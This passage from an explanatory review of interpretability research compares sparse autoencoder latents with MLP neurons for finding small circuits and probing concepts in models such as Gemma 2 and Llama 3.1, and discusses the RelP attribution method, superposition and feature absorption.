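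SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller, and a better way of ranking units closed this gap. The method, RelP, treats some parts of the computation as constants for the sentence at hand, including the attention weights and the normalising factors. It then multiplies the change in each unit's activation by its gradient in this simplified model. A gated neuron needs a correction because its activation is now a product of two sums, h = uv up to a constant, and

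$$u\frac{\partial h}{\partial u}+v\frac{\partial h}{\partial v}=2uv=2h.$$

The gradients would therefore count every path through the neuron twice, so RelP halves them. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while their version of integrated gradients needs ten.

With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAE circuits. The neuron circuits were also small when the ranking method was given only the original sentences and not their opposite-number versions. Results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

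The figure of 200 counts a neuron once for each token at which it matters, so the number of different neurons may be lower. In a larger circuit for sentences like the one about secretaries, one neuron in layer 19 appears at the subject, the preposition after it and the noun before the verb.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 neurons with high scores on that question, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling each group changed the model's top answer in the expected way, except for the group representing states in general. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the top answer became the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the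 capital to the state.

### Small circuits and superposition

A small circuit for one task doesn't show that its neurons are monosemantic or that neurons aren't in superposition. The test sentences are about secretaries, athletes and managers. If an agreement neuron also responds to chemistry or computer code, these sentences will never trigger those responses, so the neuron's other roles can't interfere with the task.

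The neurons' descriptions suggest that many have other roles. The neuron in layer 19 that appears at three tokens is strongly negative on English plural subjects, but strongly positive on what seem to be plural Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Another is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. These could be aspects of grammatical number, or unrelated features that share a neuron. Another neuron in the agreement circuit is, according to an automatic description, positive on production processes in the chemical industry and negative on French words such as *pourrait* ("could").

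Sparse circuits can also share many of their neurons. If Llama 3.1 8B had 10,000 abilities that each depended on 200 of its roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, the average neuron would contribute to more than four of them. Most neurons would then be polysemantic, even though each circuit was tiny. The three neurons that together detected "social security" are a small example of this sharing.

Arora and colleagues' result weakens one argument for SAEs, that neurons are too entangled to provide a compact account of what a model does, because neurons did provide one at least on this task. Testing superposition itself would require finding circuits for many unrelated tasks and measuring how often they share neurons, and whether the shared neurons carry different information in each.

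### What SAEs still offer

Supporters of SAEs can reply that their main purpose is to find features that nobody has labelled, while probing tests them on problems that already have labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a possible example of this use, a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with a well-known dataset of grammaticality judgements. Three large language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and the result differed from about 25% of the labels. On the sentences that appeared to be mislabelled, the latent matched the corrected labels more often than a logistic regression trained on the original ones. Logistic regression also exposed the labelling errors, but it gives only one direction for the whole task, whereas an SAE can separate several independent clues.

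SAE latents may also be easier to understand than neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. If latents had clearer meanings, a circuit of 200 latents would explain more than an equally accurate circuit of 200 neurons. But absorption shows that a latent's apparent meaning can have hidden exceptions, and automatic interpretability scores don't settle how clear the meanings are either. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, an SAE with a nearly fixed decoder scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. An SAE with a fixed encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7, so training does make latents more interpretable.

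Some of the flaws may be fixable. Matryoshka SAEs, which require small subsets of the latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, had much less absorption in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark. *Feature Hedging* found that they hedge more, but that adjusting the weight on each subset gives a better balance between absorption and hedging. So far, better designs have improved probing little. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found only a slight improvement over time, too small to distinguish from chance.

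Leask and colleagues suggest treating SAEs as practical tools and trying several sizes for each task. Arora and colleagues want every new dictionary method to be compared with MLP neurons. For sparse probing, a fair comparison would involve training an SAE on the activations of an MLP layer, then probing the latents and the neurons for the same concepts. It would also need random controls with as many units as the SAE, and a check of the best-scoring units on ordinary text to reveal responses unrelated to the concept.
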